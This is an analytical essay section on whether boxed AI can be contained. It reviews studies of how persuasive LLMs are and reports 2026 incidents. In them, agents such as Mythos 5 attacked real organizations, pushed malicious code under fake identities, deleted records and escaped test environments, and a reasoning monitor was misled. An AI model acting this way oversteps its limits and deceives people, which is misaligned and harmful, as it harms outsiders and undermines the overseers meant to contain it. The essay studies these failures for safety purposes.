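Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this solves only part of the problem. He accepts that people could in principle check a fixed, finite system, although this might take longer than the universe will last. But he proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. This gives developers a good reason to freeze a boxed system, or to stop and check it again after each change, though either would make it less useful. Gumbau Mezquita says that the result doesn't make self-modifying systems unsafe.

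Some people who believe nobody can contain a superintelligence mean "impossible" in a different sense. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky says he has always used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy wants proofs where he can get them. He argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but agrees that people can fully verify a noughts-and-crosses program. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues is an impossibility in the first sense and is beyond dispute given its assumptions, but whether a particular box will hold a particular AI is a question about impossibility in the second sense.

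### Which judgments still need an adversary

A builder can test each assumption behind a box by asking whether a more capable AI could make it false. An AI limited to twenty yes-or-no answers can give only about a million different sequences of answers, however capable it is. A proof that a filter passes only approved words covers every possible input, including inputs that only a superintelligence would think of. Neither judgment requires imagining what the AI would do, so anchoring on a human adversary can't distort them.

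Other assumptions could fail against a more capable AI. Engineers may believe that there are no uncounted channels, or that the real hardware behaves like the design in the proof, because they have looked for exceptions and found none, but a better engineer might find one. Estimates of what an AI could persuade people to do, or hide in a blueprint, depend even more directly on its ability. In these cases the builder has to imagine an adversary, and the diagnosis is a fair warning against imagining a human one.

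These two kinds of judgment usually occur together. Suppose a builder has proved that the filter works but thinks there is a 10 percent chance the box has an uncounted channel that only a superintelligence could find and use. The proof is equally good against a human and a superintelligence, but the builder should be at most 90 percent confident that the box would hold the superintelligence. To estimate that 10 percent, the builder had to imagine what a superintelligence could find.

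## What persuasion trials and real containment failures show

Real AI systems have now done some of what people judging a box would otherwise have to imagine. Researchers have measured how well AI persuades people in conversation, and during tests in 2026 several AI agents acted against real people and companies. None of these systems was a superintelligence, so the evidence concerns h(c) at lower levels of capability, nearer to the human prisoner's.

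### Contests between AI and human persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with a partner who tried to steer them toward a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. The partner was either one of 354 people, who earned money for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

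Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time and the answer a human partner argued for 59.9 percent of the time. The trials in which the persuader argued for a wrong answer are more relevant to containment. People who worked alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. That fell to 62.4 percent when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1 percent when Claude did. Compared with working alone, people gave about one-fifth fewer correct answers when Claude tried to mislead them and one-ninth fewer when a human did.

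Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each further question. In an exploratory analysis, quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers followed it 60.5 percent of the time afterwards, down from 72.6 percent. Quiz takers didn't become warier of human partners in the same way. A gatekeeper who talks to the same AI every day may therefore get harder to persuade if he sometimes catches it lying.

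Personal information might make an AI more persuasive than a human. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and three colleagues had 820 people debate either each other or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 82 percent higher than in debates between two people (confidence interval 26 to 161 percent). Without those details, the odds were 21 percent higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

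A much larger trial found that using personal details hardly made arguments more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Personalizing the argument added less than half a point to the shift in agreement.

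They also found that each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model moved opinions by another 1.6 points. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add less than five points, so the trend gives little reason to expect persuasive power to explode with scale. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Computing is therefore a poor measure of how persuasive developers could make a system, and a trend among existing models may not continue to a superintelligence.

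### Faster, or better at arguing

The human persuaders in these trials were mostly ordinary members of the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* set AI against much stronger opponents, including four world champion debaters, in four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Later, 43 of them returned after studying the AI that had beaten them.

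| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

Anyone who judged these systems by the most persuasive person they could think of would have underestimated them, but only moderately. The AI shifted people's views about one and a half times as much as the best human group did, and it lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers slowed it down. Without limits, it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12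 when slowed.

This looks like what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running faster. A laboratory could remove much of the advantage by delivering only short messages, with a pause before each. Trying to spot lies would probably help the gatekeeper less, because people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

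A long delay before any release might help too. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A delay of weeks would do less, because around 40 percent of the effect remained after a month in the 2025 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies find AI more persuasive than people while others find the opposite, and it attributes much of the variation to context. None of these trials tested the context of a conversation with a gatekeeper.

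### From changing a mind to opening a box

Suppose a gatekeeper rates the case for releasing an AI at 5 out of 100. If a conversation moved him by the average 14 points, he would be at 19 and still firmly opposed. But some people move by more than the average. Of those who initially opposed the view the AI argued for, 48 percent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for groups of human persuaders. However, they were changing their minds about public policy, and nobody was relying on them to refuse.

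Some trials measured what people did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions, which meant giving a name and an email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

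These are real actions, but they require little sacrifice. The petition study also found that the approaches that changed opinions most were no better than others at getting signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition. If gatekeepers respond the same way, a hostile one is fairly safe, and the laboratory should worry more about one who already feels sorry for the AI or badly wants the cure it offers. Measuring how far an AI shifts a gatekeeper's opinion might not reveal which kind he is.

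Real gatekeepers would also have some preparation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Reed Orchinik and David Rand found that a short warning before the conversation gave people some protection. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a role-playing lesson on how language models work multiplied the odds of successful persuasion by 0.58, which would lower a 50 percent persuasion rate to about 37 percent. The result only just reached statistical significance. A gatekeeper who gives in 37 percent of the time is useless, but the training was brief.

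Whether the AI can argue openly for its release also matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot spent eight weeks slipping in arguments against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation allowed. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

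The eight weeks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, that would mean a change of 1 percentage point for the eight weeks and 21 for the single conversation. For four in ten people in the covert group, the subject never came up in conversation, even though the researchers changed the platform to encourage it. People in that group were also a little more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them.

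If a gatekeeper's job is to discuss release with the AI, the AI gets an open conversation about it every day. A laboratory could avoid this by ensuring that the people who use the AI's work have no power to release it, and that the people with that power never talk to it. The AI would then have to rely on passing remarks during other work, which had very little effect in this trial. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained, so a more determined system might be more persuasive.

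### Agents that reached the outside world

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against real people or organizations during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. Agents took such actions in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

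In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a student in Texas had spotted the problem and sent a warning. AISI found no resulting harm. It stopped the tests within an hour of noticing the unauthorized activity, which had begun three days earlier.

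AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on October 23. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarizes Anthropic's verdict on its own model as severe overreach and dishonesty.

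Newer models behaved better in the reruns, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about why. The models may have improved because of better training, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. If they noticed, the reruns are weak evidence of how they would behave in real containment.

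Anthropic had already disclosed failures in its own testing. In September, it assessed four incidents in which its models got into other organizations' systems during exercises. The models were told they had no Internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and reached a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped once it concluded they were real.

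Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models misread the evidence in ways that let them carry on with the task. Its first search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other systems. One incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). In December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some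 lawyers think the EU's AI law exempts such tests as research. If so, the Commission would have little power over the test environments where these failures happened.

### Too much confidence, or ordinary carelessness

These incidents may show that people were too confident even about a fairly weak adversary. Mythos 5 is far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, yet it still surprised the specialists testing it. AISI admits that it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity, and Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning either. Anthropic later tried a type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. The monitor was another AI, however, and Mythos 5 may not have been trying to persuade it.

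The usual diagnosis, anchoring on a human-level adversary, doesn't explain this overconfidence well. Anyone who pictured a clever human hacker with an open Internet connection and a seemingly impossible task would have expected lies and fake accounts. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. That is closer to picturing an obedient tool, like the ghost in a box that Yudkowsky thought his readers imagined. The testers would have done better to assume a human-level adversary, and AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

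These incidents can also be read as ordinary lapses that reveal little about how a serious attempt at containment would hold up. AISI had deliberately turned on Internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters to find out what the models could do. It stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed software environment it ran in, or tried to. In some runs, an error in the task had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the Internet as intended. Physically disconnecting the same models would have stopped them, however badly anyone had misjudged them.

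This second reading is right about AISI's test, which was never a box. It is less convincing about Anthropic's, because Anthropic thought those environments had no connection. A real box can fail because the people who set it up made a mistake. If each new test environment had a 1 percent chance of an error like this, and the errors were independent, a company that set up 200 would have an 87 percent chance of at least one. Such errors lower h for a human prisoner as well as for a superintelligence, and they can happen without anyone being outwitted. The case of OpenAI's agents is even harder to dismiss, because they got out of an environment that was meant to hold them.

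This evidence suggests that carefully built and checked boxes are rarer than their owners think, though it doesn't show how long such a box would last. In AISI's worst case, a person with no training as a gatekeeper finally stopped the attack by saying no. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

### Most AI is no longer in a box

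Outside of testing, hardly anyone now tries to box advanced AI. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question of whether developers can keep an AI in a box with "They won't." They call the idea "rather quaint" because companies make more money from an AI that can read a customer's email and use the web.

On December 2, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to anyone who pays $20 a month. Fortune reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

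Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people cannot monitor so many interactions. If 10 million agents each took ten actions a day, and a reviewer spent five seconds on each action, the review would take about 17,000 people working full time. In practice, software, including other AI systems, has to do much of the oversight.

This makes the diagnosis much less important in practice. Companies connect AI to the Internet because customers will pay for it, and the diagnosis concerns a different mistake, trusting a barrier too much. Persuading an executive to picture a superintelligence instead of a human prisoner would change little at a company that doesn't rely on a box. The executive might still make a related mistake about a connected agent, by picturing a competent human assistant and checking the agent's work only as closely as they would check an assistant's.

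The diagnosis matters more where developers and testers still try to contain a system, mainly when training it and testing how dangerous it could be. In these settings, they often run their newest models with safeguards off, before anyone knows how capable the models are. In its October post, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic tightened its containment and paused some outside cybersecurity tests. Tighter containment should make the remaining tests safer, but fewer outside tests also mean less independent evidence about the capabilities it must withstand.
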